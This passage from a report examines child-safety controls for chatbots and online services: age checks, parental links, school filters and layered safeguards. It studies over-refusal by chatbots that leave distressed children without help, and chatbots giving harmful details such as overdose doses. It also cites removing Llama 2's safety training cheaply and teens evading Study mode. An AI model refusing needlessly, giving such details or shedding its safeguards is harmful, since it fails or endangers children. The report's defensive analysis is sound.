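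People who work with vulnerable children think refusals can do harm. For *Beyond "I Can't Help with That"*, Cha, Shukla and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 of them, including social workers, therapists and psychologists. Each participant read two or three messages from an imaginary child in trouble, along with replies to each from two real chatbots, and judged whether the replies would leave the child better or worse off. Several criticised refusals that gave the child nowhere else to turn. One said that a child who has always felt alone, and who gets no support after finally asking for it, will learn "you can never reach out for any type of support".

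The same practitioners also objected to replies that were too helpful. They were alarmed when a chatbot gave the locations of high bridges to a child who had just failed a test, and when another listed doses that could cause an overdose. Many wanted the chatbot to ask a question before answering, and the 24 parents in the earlier interviews wanted something similar. Cha and colleagues, most of whom work for Microsoft, chose pairs of replies that differed in whether they refused, so the study can't show how common refusals are. It also didn't follow any real children, and the prediction that a refusal discourages them from seeking help later is plausible but remains expert opinion.

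*A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026) analyses accounts from users of companion chatbots. Some users accept protection from sexual content but complain that blanket age restrictions also took away comfort and creative writing. Another describes telling a chatbot during a roleplay that they were underage, and says it continued to use sexual language. These accounts can't show whether wrongful blocking or missed harm is more common, but they do show that a company can block harmless uses and still fail to stop a harmful one.

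### Who finds the mistake and who can fix it

In principle, a guardian can correct a wrongful block faster than a company can. A mother who learns that the home filter blocks a counselling site can change the setting that evening, without persuading anybody. But she has to find out first, and her daughter may have been looking for that site because she didn't want to talk to her mother. Guardians are therefore least likely to hear about wrongful blocks on the subjects where the filters made the most mistakes.

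A deployer's mistakes and corrections both reach everybody, as with OpenAI's GPT-4o update, so it matters a lot how long a mistake lasts. Suppose a deployer wrongly blocks a subject that 100,000 teenagers want to ask about, and takes 30 days to fix it. The teenagers are then wrongly blocked for a combined 3 million days. Now suppose families choose instead, and one in ten picks a setting that wrongly blocks the same subject. If a tenth of those parents notice and correct it at once, the other 9,000 teenagers stay blocked, which adds up to about 3.3 million days over a year, roughly the same as under the deployer. If the deployer overlooks the problem for the whole year, its total rises to 36.5 million days.

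The British complaints only partly support the idea that a central error needs fixing only once. Several networks bought their lists from the same suppliers, so correcting an error for one network often unblocked the site on others. Some errors disappeared without any complaint. Filters had blocked the sites of over 100 businesses that unblock drains, perhaps because "unblock" can also mean getting round a filter, and by 2019 only three were still blocked at default settings.

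Mobile operators often unblocked an individual site without fixing the cause of the error. When the BBFC told them on appeal that they should not block commercial VPN services, they unblocked the services that had appealed but left hundreds of similar sites blocked. They may have been reluctant to apply the decision more widely because blocking VPNs helps stop children from getting around the filter. A company that is blamed for what it lets through, and hears nothing about what it wrongly blocks, also has little reason to look for these errors.

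Chatbots could make this worse, because a refused answer has no owner to complain about it. Of the people who told Open Rights Group how they were connected to a blocked site, three quarters owned it and only about one in six used it. Owners complained because they were losing customers or clients. When a chatbot refuses to answer a teenager's question about contraception, no business loses a sale, and only the teenager knows, who may be too embarrassed to report it. A company that relied on complaints would probably conclude, as the working group did in 2015, that it had no problem.

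Guardians also have limited power to correct a chatbot, since no parental setting changes the model's training or the fixed rules for minors. A teenager whose question is wrongly blocked can rephrase it, which is quicker than any appeal, but rephrasing also works for someone with a dangerous request. Adults whom a company mistakes for minors can at least get the restrictions lifted by proving their age.

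Unlike a parent, a deployer can look for its own mistakes. It could send harmless questions about puberty, contraception, sexuality and medication from test accounts registered to teenagers, alongside dangerous ones that the chatbot should refuse, and publish both error rates. Clinicians could write the questions, as they wrote the scenarios that Mock and colleagues used. With 400 harmless questions, the deployer could estimate a true refusal rate of 5% to within about two percentage points. The Youth AI Safety Institute has already sent thousands of prompts from teenagers' accounts, so outsiders could run the same test and repeat it each time the company changed the model.

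## Children who get round controls or are taken for adults

Tests that use teenagers' accounts measure how a chatbot responds when it has the user's correct age. A 14-year-old whose account lists their age as 19 gets an adult's answers, however good the protections for minors are. Other teenagers keep an account with the correct age but unlink it from a guardian, change a setting, or move to another network or chatbot. Each of these steps gets around some protections but not others.

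| What the child uses | What stops working | What still applies |
|---|---|---|
| A false birthday | The deployer's protections for minors | Protections for all users, and controls on the device |
| An unlinked account | The guardian's settings and alerts | The deployer's protections for minors |
| A changed setting | That one control | Everything else |
| A different network | The home or school filter, and rules that depend on location | Protections tied to the account |
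| A different service | Everything the first deployer does | Controls on the device, and the new service's own rules |
| An open-weight model run at home | All server-side enforcement | Controls on the device, and whatever the model's training still prevents |

### False birthdays

The best evidence on age checks comes from Britain, where since July 2025 the Online Safety Act has required many services to keep children away from pornography and other seriously harmful material. BMG Research's *Children's circumvention behaviours online* (2026), commissioned by the British government, reports a May 2026 survey of 2,299 children aged 11 to 17. Thirty-nine per cent said they had got round an age check, and another 14% said they had tried and failed. About a quarter of all the children said they had succeeded by pretending to be someone older, most often with a false date of birth.

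Ofcom's *Report on the use of age assurance* (2026) gives a much lower figure, with only 5% of children aged 13 to 17 saying they had got round a check in the past year. But Ofcom asked about stronger checks, such as face scans and photo ID, while BMG Research counted any check, including a tick box. Both figures may be too low, because children may not want to admit getting round a check, and most of BMG Research's respondents answered on a device that a parent had just handed them.

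Stronger checks seem harder to get round. Of the children who had pretended to be older, 11% had used a parent's or relative's ID, and they made up less than 3% of all the children surveyed. However, fewer than half of the children had ever faced a stronger check, so the figure could rise as these checks spread.

Ofcom's data on dating apps are less encouraging. In December 2025, 12% of internet users aged 15 to 17 visited at least one of the three most popular dating apps, the same share as in May, before the new duties began. The December figure is based on only 118 teenagers, so the survey could have missed a fall of several points. The four dating services Ofcom examined all estimated age from users' faces, but two didn't check that a live person was in front of the camera.

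Getting past a check doesn't always lead to harm. About half of the children who had done so told BMG Research that they later came across harmful material, but some of them would probably have seen it anyway.

ChatGPT relies on the birthday a person gives when opening an account. Testers for the Youth AI Safety Institute registered accounts with ages from 13 to 19 and never had to prove those ages.

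### Unlinked accounts and changed settings

No company appears to have published how often teenagers unlink from a guardian. Meta says over 90% of families using supervision still had it after 30 days, which suggests that most teenagers who accept a link keep it for at least a month. OpenAI notifies the parent when a teenager unlinks on ChatGPT, which may discourage some teenagers from doing so. Among children who had got round an age check, 39% told BMG Research that notifying their parents would put them off.

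A teenager can also get round a parent's settings without unlinking their accounts. The Youth AI Safety Institute tested Study Hours, a schedule during which a teenager's new chats start in Study mode. Testers could leave the mode with one small edit per chat, and ChatGPT then completed every assignment they gave it. Even without that edit, on a linked 13-year-old's account with Study Hours on, 43% of replies to homework requests came with a pop-up that included the option "Show me the answer".

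OpenAI's help page accurately describes Study Hours as controlling how new chats start, but many parents would expect a schedule they set to apply for the whole session. Quiet Hours was stricter because it shut the app down completely, but it relied on information from the teenager's own device that the teenager could change.

These are flaws in OpenAI's design, not limits on parental control in general. OpenAI could apply both schedules on its own servers, and the institute recommends that it enforce the parent's schedule for teenagers this way.

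### Different networks

In 2015, parents thought children were better at getting round controls than children said they were. In an Ofcom survey that year, reported by ISPreview, a quarter of parents thought their child could get past the broadband provider's filter. Among children aged 12 to 15, 10% said they knew how to disable a filter and 6% knew how to use a proxy site or a virtual private network (VPN), but only 1% had used either.

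The gap between the parents' 25% and the children's 1% is misleading, because the parents were guessing what a child could do and the children were reporting what they had done. It is fairer to compare the 25% with the 10% of children who knew how to disable a filter. That comparison is still imperfect, because the parents' children were aged 5 to 15 and a child who had got round a filter had a reason to deny it.

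VPNs are now much more common. A VPN sends a device's traffic through another computer, which hides the sites visited from the home filter and can make the user appear to be in another country. In a 2026 BMG Research survey, 26% of 13- to 15-year-olds said they had used a VPN in the previous three months.

Ofcom estimates that daily users of VPN apps in Britain rose from 1.2 million before age checks began in July 2025 to 2.2 million at its latest count. Its earlier estimate, from a different data supplier, was that daily users jumped to about 1.5 million and then fell to 900,000 by November. It is therefore uncertain how much of the increase has lasted, and neither set of figures separates children from adults.

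Surveys suggest that adults account for most of the rise in VPN use. Freeman-Tayler (2025), in *New data shows no rise in children’s VPN use*, reports that the British charity Internet Matters found no evidence of children turning to VPNs to avoid the new checks. In Ofcom's survey that October, 4% of parents said their child had started using a VPN in the past three months. A few months later, 5% of children told Ofcom they had used one in the previous six months to reach material or features meant for older people. BMG Research found that 10% of children said they had at some time got round a check by changing their apparent location.

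A child with a VPN on their phone may not be trying to get round controls. Privacy was the most common reason children gave BMG Research for using one, and 43% of users said a parent paid for it.

For chatbots, a VPN mainly helps a child get round the home filter, since protections tied to a teenager's account should still apply once the child signs in. But a VPN might also remove protections that the deployer offers only where the law requires them. For example, if a company applied California's two-hour limit only to users who appeared to be in California, a child there might avoid it by using a VPN.

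### Different services

Changing services may be the most common way to avoid a check. In the BMG Research survey, 53% of children said they had deliberately chosen a website, app or game to avoid one. Thirty-seven per cent had picked a service because it had no check, and 34% because its check looked easy to beat.

Pornography sites show the same pattern. Ofcom found that many sites lost a large share of their visitors after introducing age checks, while some without checks became more popular. Almost half of the pornography services that children visited had no check. Ofcom still concludes that the checks deter many children, which is plausible because a child who meets one may give up.

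There seems to be no comparable survey for chatbots. A teenager who can no longer use Character.AI's companions can look for another companion app, and the linked guardian, settings and alerts don't carry over. The parent gets no notice, because the old account is still linked, just inactive. Laws that cover every chatbot reduce this problem, but only for companies against which a state can enforce them.

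### Models with no deployer

Open-weight models have trained parameters that anyone can download. Many companies run these models on their own servers for the public, but a person can also run one on a home computer. In that case, no deployer receives the messages, so nobody can apply an age signal or a classifier, or alert a parent.

The model's training still has some effect, but anyone with the parameters can change it. In *BadLlama* (2023), Gade and colleagues reported removing the safety training from a version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200 while keeping its general abilities. People can share altered models, so a teenager wouldn't need the skill to alter one. The original developer can't correct copies that people have already downloaded.

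There appears to be no survey of how many children run models at home. The number is probably small, since free chatbots are easier to use and the strongest open-weight models need expensive hardware. But smaller models run on ordinary laptops, and curious teenagers may try them for harmless reasons.

A parent who manages the child's computer can stop the child from installing new software or ask what a program is for, which no deployer can do. Controls on the device are therefore worth keeping even if deployers' protections become very good.

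### Australia's under-16 rule

Australia has tested on a national scale whether companies can keep children out. Since 10 December 2025, certain social media companies have had to take reasonable steps to prevent under-16s from having accounts. In *Early days Early Insights* (2026), the country's online safety regulator, eSafety, describes its surveys of children and parents shortly before the rule began and again in March and April 2026.

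Over those months, the share of under-16s with an account fell by about a fifth, from 52.4% to 42.1%, which eSafety (2026) calls a modest but statistically significant decline. EconoTimes' *eSafety Survey Finds Lower Share of Children With Restricted Accounts* (2026) reports that 81.5% of the 10- to 15-year-olds had used at least one restricted platform in the previous four weeks. At least 39% of the children must therefore have used one without an account of their own, perhaps by watching videos without signing in or by borrowing someone else's account. The rule covers only accounts, so it does not forbid watching without signing in.

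Platforms caused some of the failure. eSafety's *Social Media Minimum Age* (2026), a compliance update from March, found that some platforms had prompted users who had declared an age under 16 to try an age check. Some also let children repeat the same check until they got a result of 16 or over.

Repetition can defeat even a fairly accurate check. If a child has probability q of passing by mistake on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance of passing at least once in k attempts is

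1 − (1 − q)ᵏ

If each attempt had an independent 10% chance of success, a child would pass within five attempts 41% of the time and within ten 65%. Real attempts aren't independent, because the same face tends to get similar age estimates, so a 10-year-old might never pass while a 15-year-old soon does. A platform can largely prevent children from passing through repeated tries by limiting attempts or requiring a different kind of check after a failure.

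eSafety's *Five social media platforms flagged for compliance issues* announced that the regulator was moving to enforcement. In December 2026, iTnews' *Meta says Australia social media ban hit 1.5 million teen accounts* reported Meta's own count for the first year. A count of affected accounts doesn't show how many children stayed away, since one child can have several accounts and open another.

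The survey took place three months after the rule took effect, and eSafety plans to follow more than 4,000 children and families for two years. The early result suggests that a legal duty on companies can quickly remove some children's accounts, but that a deployer merely told to keep children out will miss most of them at first.

### How ChatGPT estimates age

OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* describes a system that estimates whether an account belongs to someone under 18, so that OpenAI doesn't rely only on the stated birthday. Its inputs include the general topics a user discusses, the times of day when the user is active, and how long the account has existed. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* also lists the user's stated age and patterns of use over time.

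If the system predicts that a user may be under 18, ChatGPT turns on the protections for teenagers. The account stays open and shows no advertisements. A user who had been on the adult version gets an email and a prompt to verify their age.

An adult can appeal through Persona, an outside company that checks a live selfie, a government ID, or both, depending on the country. OpenAI says Persona deletes the images within seven days and passes on only the result and age information such as a birth date. If Persona confirms that the user is an adult, ChatGPT removes the protections and stops predicting the account's age. The adult won't be mistaken for a minor again, but the system also won't detect a child who later uses the account.

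Some adults object to the appeal itself. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* quotes one who would rather delete their account than send a selfie.

The system also took minors for adults in about 12% of cases, according to The Decoder, which cites a *Wall Street Journal* report from March 2026. The Decoder also says that ChatGPT had about 100 million users under 18 each week. If that rate applied to all of them, about 12 million would have been taken for adults. The error mattered especially because OpenAI was planning an adult mode with erotic content, which it has since postponed.

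The Youth AI Safety Institute got a worse result. Its testers registered several accounts as 19-year-olds, then used them as young teenagers might. Over seven days they sent about 1,000 prompts in more than 160 chats, during and after school hours. They asked about starting puberty, locker combinations, summer camps and middle-school homework, and sometimes said they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged in its replies that the user was 13, but never moved any of the accounts to the teenage protections.

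If the system missed only 12% of minors on accounts like these, it would miss all three less than once in 500 tries. The two findings may still be compatible, because the 12% figure may describe established accounts, while the testers' accounts may have been too new for a confident prediction. Adults posing as children may also leave different patterns of use from real children. But a real teenager could also open a new account and might then go a week without protection, which is a long time.

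The replies are harder to excuse than the missing prediction. If a chatbot tells a user that they are 13, the deployer has the information and has failed to pass it to the system that sets the protections. A statement of age can be a joke or part of a story, so OpenAI would be right not to act on every one. But repeated statements, backed by homework and talk of puberty, should at least lead it to apply the teenage protections until the user verifies their age.

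Ofcom has similar doubts about age prediction on social media. It asked four services how many users they were protecting as children and compared the answers with its own estimates of how many children used each one. Some services' figures were consistently lower. Part of the difference may come from people who weren't signed in, but Ofcom thinks some services may have missed a significant proportion of children. It wants companies to replace or supplement these systems unless they can prove the systems work.

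### Counting both errors

Even an accurate system makes many mistakes when it judges a large number of people. Let N be the number of users and m the share who are minors. If the system detects a share d of the minors and wrongly restricts a share e of the adults, then

minors missed = N × m × (1 − d)

adults restricted = N × (1 − m) × e

Suppose a chatbot has 100 million users, of whom 10% are minors. The system detects 90% of the minors and wrongly classifies 5% of the adults as minors. It would miss 1 million minors and restrict 4.5 million adults. A third of the people under the teenage protections would be adults, even though the system classifies 95% of all adults correctly.

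Suppose the company made the system more cautious, which raised detection of minors to 95% but also raised the error rate for adults to 10%. The system would protect another 500,000 minors and restrict another 4.5 million adults, or nine adults for each additional minor.

An adult whom ChatGPT mistakes for a teenager can still use it for work and can appeal, so a fairly cautious age check seems reasonable. The same caution would be harder to justify at a company that excludes minors altogether, because an adult mistaken for a minor would lose access.

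Far fewer people still have to prove their age when a company predicts age than when it checks everyone. In the first example, at most 4.5 million adults need to show a face or an ID, compared with 90 million under a universal check. However, prediction misses a million minors.

Appeals will correct some of the errors, but nobody outside the companies can tell how many. Of the 32 services Ofcom questioned about their age checks, only six supplied data on how many appeals succeeded.

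### Age signals from phones and app stores

Another way to reduce both errors is to ask for the child's age once, when someone sets up the phone. California's Digital Age Assurance Act of 2025 (AB 1043), due to take effect on 1 January 2027, requires the company behind a device's operating system, such as Apple or Google, to ask the account holder for the user's birth date or age. The system then gives apps the user's age bracket: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or 18 and over.

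An app's developer must request this signal, and the law then treats the developer as knowing the user's age range. If the developer has clear and convincing information that the signal is wrong, it must rely on that information instead. A chatbot company with weeks of conversations from a user who says they are 13 might well have such information. The state attorney general can seek up to $2,500 per affected child for a negligent violation and up to $7,500 for an intentional one.

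The law doesn't require anybody to show an ID. Utah and Texas passed stricter laws in 2025 that require app stores to verify users' ages and get a parent's consent before a minor downloads an app. This gives parents a veto over each app, but it also brings back the problem of checking adults' ages.

California's approach would deal best with false birthdays. A child whose parent entered the right age couldn't pass as 19 by typing a new birthday into ChatGPT's app. The parent would need to act only once, during a set-up that nobody can skip, instead of linking an account on every service. If the child moved to another chatbot app, that app would get the same signal. Adults would have to give an app only an age bracket, which reveals much less than a passport.

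But the signal is wrong if somebody enters the wrong age. A teenager who sets up a phone alone can enter a false age as easily as on ChatGPT, and some parents will enter an adult's age to avoid the restrictions. In the BMG Research survey, one in ten of the children who had got round an age check had learned how from a parent or guardian. On a shared tablet, the signal describes the registered person, who may not be the one using it. A child could also open a chatbot in a web browser, where a signal designed for apps may not reach the company.

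An age bracket protects children only if the company acts on it. AB 1043 supplies the bracket, but other laws, such as SB 1119, are needed to set what a chatbot must then do. AB 1043 would not fix a parent's schedule that a teenager can easily avoid, or help with an open-weight model whose user has no reason to request an age signal.

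## Schools and libraries as holders of the controls

A school can avoid some of these problems. It knows each pupil's date of birth, often owns the laptop, and creates the pupil's account, so a 14-year-old can't register as 19 or unlink from the adult in charge. A public library knows much less about its users. Many are adults, and the staff have never met some of them.

Schools and libraries have staff to manage controls and can use their contracts to demand changes from suppliers. Governments can order them to use a control or make funding depend on using one, which would be far harder with parents. But a school sets one rule for children from hundreds of families, and a parent who dislikes it has to persuade the school to change it.

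### Filters in return for funding

The federal E-rate programme gives US schools and libraries discounts on internet access. Those that claim the discount must use a filter under the Children's Internet Protection Act of 2000 (CIPA). USAC's *CIPA*, a guide from the company that administers the programme, explains that the filter must block obscene images and child pornography for everyone, and images "harmful to minors" for anyone under 17. Schools must also monitor what minors do online. Local school boards and libraries decide what else is unsuitable for children.

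The compulsory filter covers images but not text, so it would not apply to a conversation in which a chatbot coached a child to starve themselves. A school board could still choose to block the chatbot.

In June 2000, before the act, 93% of libraries did not impose filters on adults, according to the ACLU's *Plaintiffs' Joint Proposed Findings of Fact*, a court filing that takes the figure from facts both sides accepted. Libraries, library users and web publishers sued over the act's rules for libraries, but not its rules for schools.

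In *American Library Association v. United States*, Chief Judge Becker (2002) set out the findings of a three-judge trial court. Each filter the experts tested wrongly blocked at least tens of thousands of web pages, even by its maker's own definitions. One classed a Christian orphanage in Honduras as sexually explicit, and another put a Buddhist nun's home page under nudity. The government's own expert examined blocked pages that library users had tried to open, and concluded that between 6% and 15% contained nothing that met the filters' definitions. This percentage is more useful than the total number of wrongly blocked pages, because library users may never have tried to open many of those pages.

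The judges also found that filters let a good deal of pornography through, and they struck down the rules for libraries. The act allowed librarians to disable a filter for lawful purposes, but the judges thought embarrassment would stop many people from asking.

The U.S. Supreme Court reversed this decision by six votes to three in *United States v. American Library Association* (2003). Chief Justice William Rehnquist, writing for four justices, compared filtering to a library's choice of books. He wrote that most libraries already kept pornography off their shelves, and that Congress could attach conditions to the funding it gave. He accepted that filters made mistakes, but thought an adult could easily ask a librarian to unblock a site or turn the filter off.

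Justices Anthony Kennedy and Stephen Breyer, whose votes completed the majority, also gave weight to that option. Kennedy thought the challenge had little merit if a librarian would lift the filter for an adult "without significant delay", and an adult whose library failed to do so could still sue. Justice John Paul Stevens objected in dissent that people who can't see what a filter hides don't know whether it is worth asking a librarian to lift it.

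The ruling gave children less, because under the E-rate rules staff may disable the filter only while an adult is using the computer. A 14-year-old can ask a librarian to unblock a counselling site the filter has misclassified, but she has to tell a stranger which site she wants.

### What American school filters block

Some of the best recent evidence comes from records that 16 school districts released to The Markup, a news organisation that investigates technology. The Markup's *Schools Were Just Supposed To Block Porn* (2024) reports that the districts' filters logged over 1.9 billion blocks in a month. That total includes every blocked advert or image within a page, so pupils noticed far fewer. The districts may not be typical, because The Markup chose many of them after they made headlines for banning library books.

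Games and social media were the most frequently blocked categories. Pornography and nudity did not reach the top ten in any of the 13 districts that disclosed their categories. This suggests that schools use filters largely to prevent distraction. The filter may also deter pupils from trying to open pornography on a school laptop, so the low number of blocks doesn't show that it is unnecessary.

Only a handful of the districts blocked sex education sites, but some of the blocks could do real harm. The Rockwood district in Missouri stopped its younger pupils from opening the website of the Trevor Project, which offers suicide prevention for LGBTQ+ young people, but left anti-LGBTQ+ sites available. Securly, a filter used in more than 20,000 schools, has a "sexual content" category that covers sexual health and LGBTQ+ advocacy but not pornography, so an administrator could easily block it by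 mistake. The filter on take-home laptops in Albuquerque stopped a pupil of about 13 from searching for "suicide prevention", according to WIRED's investigation *Inside America's School Internet Censorship Machine*.

American law gives schools a reason to block too much. Under the Children's Internet Protection Act (CIPA), the Federal Communications Commission can refuse subsidies to a district that doesn't filter out pornography, but the act sets no penalty for excessive filtering.

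The First Amendment gives pupils one protection against public schools that they lack against parents. More than a decade ago, a court in Missouri ruled against a district whose filter blocked supportive LGBTQ+ sites and allowed hostile ones. But such remedies are slow. Cameron Samuels, a pupil in Texas, first encountered a similar filter in ninth grade and did not get the category unblocked for high schools until the final year. Ten of the 16 districts gave pupils no way to appeal, and three others took requests only through teachers.

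The Markup's *Online Censorship In Schools Is 'More Pervasive' Than Expected, New Data Shows* (2025) reports a national survey by the Center for Democracy and Technology. About 70% of both teachers and pupils said filters got in the way of schoolwork. In the previous year's survey, 57% of teachers had said so, with 62% saying so in high-poverty schools and 50% in lower-poverty schools. Filters presumably hinder pupils who have no other internet connection the most.

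Scott Hansen, who runs technology for a Florida school district, told The Markup that the most widely used filters now categorise sites well and that few teachers ask for changes. But few requests are weak evidence that the filters work well, as few complaints were in Britain, because many pupils don't know they can ask.

### False alarms from monitoring software

Many American schools also use software that scans what pupils write in their school accounts and alerts staff to signs of self-harm or violence. The companies that sell it rarely publish error rates, but in 2025 the Associated Press analysed records from the school district in Lawrence, Kansas, where one product, Gaggle, had flagged more than 1,200 incidents in ten months. School officials judged almost two thirds of them to be non-issues, including over 200 from homework. In one photography class, the software wrongly flagged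 pupils' pictures as nudity, and the school called the pupils to the office.

About 400 alerts were therefore worth attention, which may be enough to justify the false ones. But the records can't show how many pupils in danger the software missed, or whether any alert prevented an injury. Researchers at RAND, a think tank, reviewed the field in 2023 and found little evidence about the software's accuracy, benefits or risks.

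A false alarm sent to a school can do more harm than one sent to a parent. The Associated Press also described a 13-year-old girl in Tennessee who spent a night in a cell after monitoring software flagged an offensive joke in a school chat. A parent who received the same alert would probably have talked to her first.

### England's standards for AI products

England's Department for Education has written detailed standards for AI products in schools. The latest version, *Generative AI* (2026), dates from 19 January 2026. The standards are guidance rather than law, although parts overlap with data protection and online safety laws. The 2025 version allowed a separate filter added on top of a product, but the department now expects the supplier to build the filter in.

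The table gives the main expectations for products that pupils use.

| Subject | What the supplier should build in | What the school sets or watches |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful content | A filter that works throughout a conversation, in several languages, and on any device where the pupil uses a school account | Permission levels for different users, and reports of attempts to reach prohibited content |
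| Signs of danger | Detection of distress and of disclosures, with replies that always direct the pupil to human help | The contact details of its safeguarding lead, who receives the alerts |
| Time | Default limits, including a hard limit that the pupil can't bypass | A teacher can reset the session, or override the limit and record why |
| Schoolwork | Hints first, and a full solution only after a genuine attempt | Reports on how often each pupil asks the product to do the work |
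| Emotional dependence | No flattery, no claims to feelings, and no "I think" outside a framed roleplay | Reports on each pupil's level of engagement, with worrying cases flagged |

A supplier should not activate the product until the school has entered the details of its safeguarding lead, the member of staff responsible for child protection. Chatbot companies can alert only the few parents who link an account, but once one person at the school fills in one form, every pupil has an adult who can receive an alert. That adult is also not the pupil's parent, which matters if the danger is at home.

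The weakness of this approach is that it can produce too many alerts. The department wants products to detect negative emotional language, any reference to depression or anxiety, and bursts of use at night. A pupil writing an essay on *Hamlet* could easily trigger alerts for the first two.

Suppose 1,000 pupils each have one conversation a day on 190 school days, and 1 conversation in 2,000 raises a real concern. A detector that caught 90% of those and wrongly flagged 1% of the rest would report about 85 real cases and 1,900 false alarms a year, or about ten false alarms every school day. The department allows for milder responses, such as pointing the pupil to a support page. A supplier could also alert staff only in the clearest cases, but it would then miss more of the unclear ones.

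The standards also expose pupils to a lot of observation. Reports on emotional engagement should describe the kind of information a pupil shares, not its content, but the product must log every prompt and reply. Although suppliers should restrict access to authorised staff, a pupil who wants to ask something privately would still be wise to ask it elsewhere.

Schools have their own duties, which apply to all internet use. Under the Department for Education's *Filtering and monitoring*, each school should make a senior leader and a governor responsible, record what it blocks and why, and give staff and pupils different levels of access. It should receive monitoring reports weekly, and immediately for high-risk incidents. Filters must include two official lists of illegal sites that even the school's own administrators cannot disable. The school decides what else to block.

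Unlike CIPA, the English rules warn schools about overblocking. A filter should not unreasonably affect teaching or prevent pupils from learning to manage risk. According to SWGfL's *Keeping Children Safe in Education 2026* (2026), the statutory guidance has required an annual review of filtering and monitoring since September 2026.

Enforcement of the AI standards is much weaker. When the department published the new version, Davies suspected that many tools in schools would not yet meet it (*Student Voice and the EdTech Product Safety Expectations*, 2026). Suppliers mostly assess themselves. For example, Third Space Learning's *DfE Generative AI Product Safety Standards* (2026) is the company's own account of how its spoken maths tutor complies. The EDDS Institute told Parliament that certification schemes for educational technology rely heavily on sellers' documents, with little independent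 checking.

The government has begun to respond. Lucas (2026) reports in *Ed tech certification scheme* that the department plans to run a certification scheme itself and may make it compulsory if too few companies join. A week after that announcement, the minister Paul Waugh said that AI chatbots should not be used in schools, according to Tes' *AI chatbots should not be used in schools, says minister* (2026). The department's own standards cover chatbots and personal tutors, so schools could use clarification on which chatbots he meant.

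### Products that start switched off

Google's Workspace for Education is a set of tools, including email and documents, that schools manage centrally. An administrator can turn the Gemini chatbot on or off for a whole school or for one group, such as a single year. Google treats accounts at primary and secondary schools as under-18 accounts unless the administrator marks them as adult. Google first offered Gemini to teenagers with school accounts in 2024, with the chatbot off by default. Microsoft did the same in 2025 when it opened its Copilot chatbot to pupils aged 13 and over.

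Under this arrangement, pupils cannot use the chatbot until the school opens the settings. Inaction by a school is therefore much less risky than inaction by a parent, which usually leaves the child with access. Having to open the settings also gives the school a reason to look at them.

The administrator's main choice is still whether pupils get the chatbot at all. A school can decide that 16-year-olds may use Gemini and 12-year-olds may not, but Google decides how Gemini answers a question about fasting. Schools that want more control over the replies need a product that lets them write instructions for the model, or a supplier willing to change its own instructions.

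Vendors can also add new features to software that a school bought years ago. In April 2026 a member of Parliament asked whether schools and parents must consent before AI features in Google Workspace reach primary pupils. The minister replied in *Primary Education* (Bailey, 2026) that schools should carefully assess any use of AI by pupils, and referred to the product standards. A feature that is off by default gives the school time to make that assessment.

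### High uptake, limited reach

Low uptake is much less of a problem in institutions than in families. Almost all American schools use a web filter, while only a few per cent of teenagers appear to have a linked parent, based on the companies' own records. In a district with 20,000 pupils, one administrator can cover everybody in an afternoon, whereas parents would cover only 400 pupils at 2% uptake.

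Greater care is only part of the reason schools have reached this level. Most libraries did not filter adults' internet access until Congress tied funding to filters, and English schools have a statutory duty. The government already expects that participation may be low where it is voluntary, as with certification for suppliers.

Even where filters are widely used, pupils get around them. In the Center for Democracy and Technology's survey, three quarters of teachers said pupils used workarounds, though this doesn't show how many pupils do. The methods are simple. One pupil in Missouri told The Markup that, to finish an essay on *Jane Eyre*, she opened blocked pages on her phone using mobile data and emailed the files to her school account.

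Where the 14-year-old asks about not eating decides how much the school can do.

| Where the pupil asks | What the school controls |
|---|---|
| School account on a school laptop, at school or at home | The filter, the monitoring software and the chatbot's settings |
| School account on the pupil's own phone | The chatbot's settings and alerts |
| Personal account on a school laptop | The filter and monitoring software, which may block the chatbot or record what the pupil types |
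| Personal account on the pupil's own phone, using mobile data | Nothing |

In the second row, the school's controls extend further than its web filter could. The last row probably covers most of the private conversations that worry parents. A school open six and a half hours a day, 190 days a year, has its pupils for about 1,235 hours a year, less than a quarter of their waking hours.

School laptops extend that reach, and the school's responsibility, into the evening. Powell's *School Issued Devices Should Not Rely on Filtering Alone* relays a statement the UK Safer Internet Centre made after press reports that children had encountered grooming, self-harm content and pornography on school-issued devices. Schools can protect devices they manage much better than ones they don't, as the centre argues, but filtering alone can't stop every harm. Responding to alerts after hours is even harder.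 If a pupil tells the school's chatbot at eleven on a Saturday night that she wants to die, the safeguarding lead may not read the message until Monday. The department asks suppliers to send high-risk alerts within an agreed time, but a prompt alert helps only if somebody is on duty to receive it.

Strict rules at school can also push pupils towards their personal accounts, which the school can't control and parents probably haven't restricted. A school that wants pupils to use the version it controls has to offer one they would choose. A tutor that gives only hints may be better for their learning, but pupils are unlikely to choose it the night before an essay is due.

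## What several layers of safeguards achieve together

A pupil who moves from the school's chatbot to a personal account loses the school's controls but keeps the deployer's, and perhaps a parent's. With overlapping protection, which engineers call defence in depth, one layer may catch what another misses. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert assessment written for governments, considers several independent, overlapping layers advisable for general-purpose AI. But *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* says that "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth". A layer's value depends on how many children have it, how much it misses, and whether the other layers miss the same things.

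### Multiplying the misses

The following example is illustrative, and its rates are assumptions, not measurements. Suppose a deployer's protections miss 25% of harmful exchanges. A household control is on in 10% of homes and misses 30% of the harmful exchanges that reach it. If the two layers fail independently, so that a miss by one makes a miss by the other no more likely, the share that gets past both is

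0.25 × (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.3) = 0.2325

or about 23%. The 0.9 stands for the homes without the control, where everything the deployer missed gets through. At 60% uptake, the calculation becomes 0.25 × (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.3), which gives 14.5%.

These averages combine two groups of children. In homes with the control, 7.5% of harmful exchanges get through, compared with 25% in homes without it. Higher uptake helps only the children whose homes add the control. The overall figure would fall from 23% to below 19% if the deployer cut its own misses from 25% to 20%, or if uptake rose from 10% to about 37%. Cutting the deployer's misses is probably easier, since companies' records suggest that few families link accounts.

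The assumed miss rates are not obviously too high. In *Safety-Flag* (2026), a test of automated moderators, the openly available classifiers Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma missed 34.5% and 50.2% of harmful items. For the second layer, *SaplingGuard* (Tan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested an external safeguard for adolescents that builds a profile of the user, assesses the risk in context, and rewrites the message so that the chatbot can answer the underlying question safely. The average rate of harmful responses fell from 17.1% to 5.3%, so about 31% of the harmful responses remained, close to the 30% in the example. A household control that only limits hours would miss far more, because it doesn't act on the conversation itself as SaplingGuard does.

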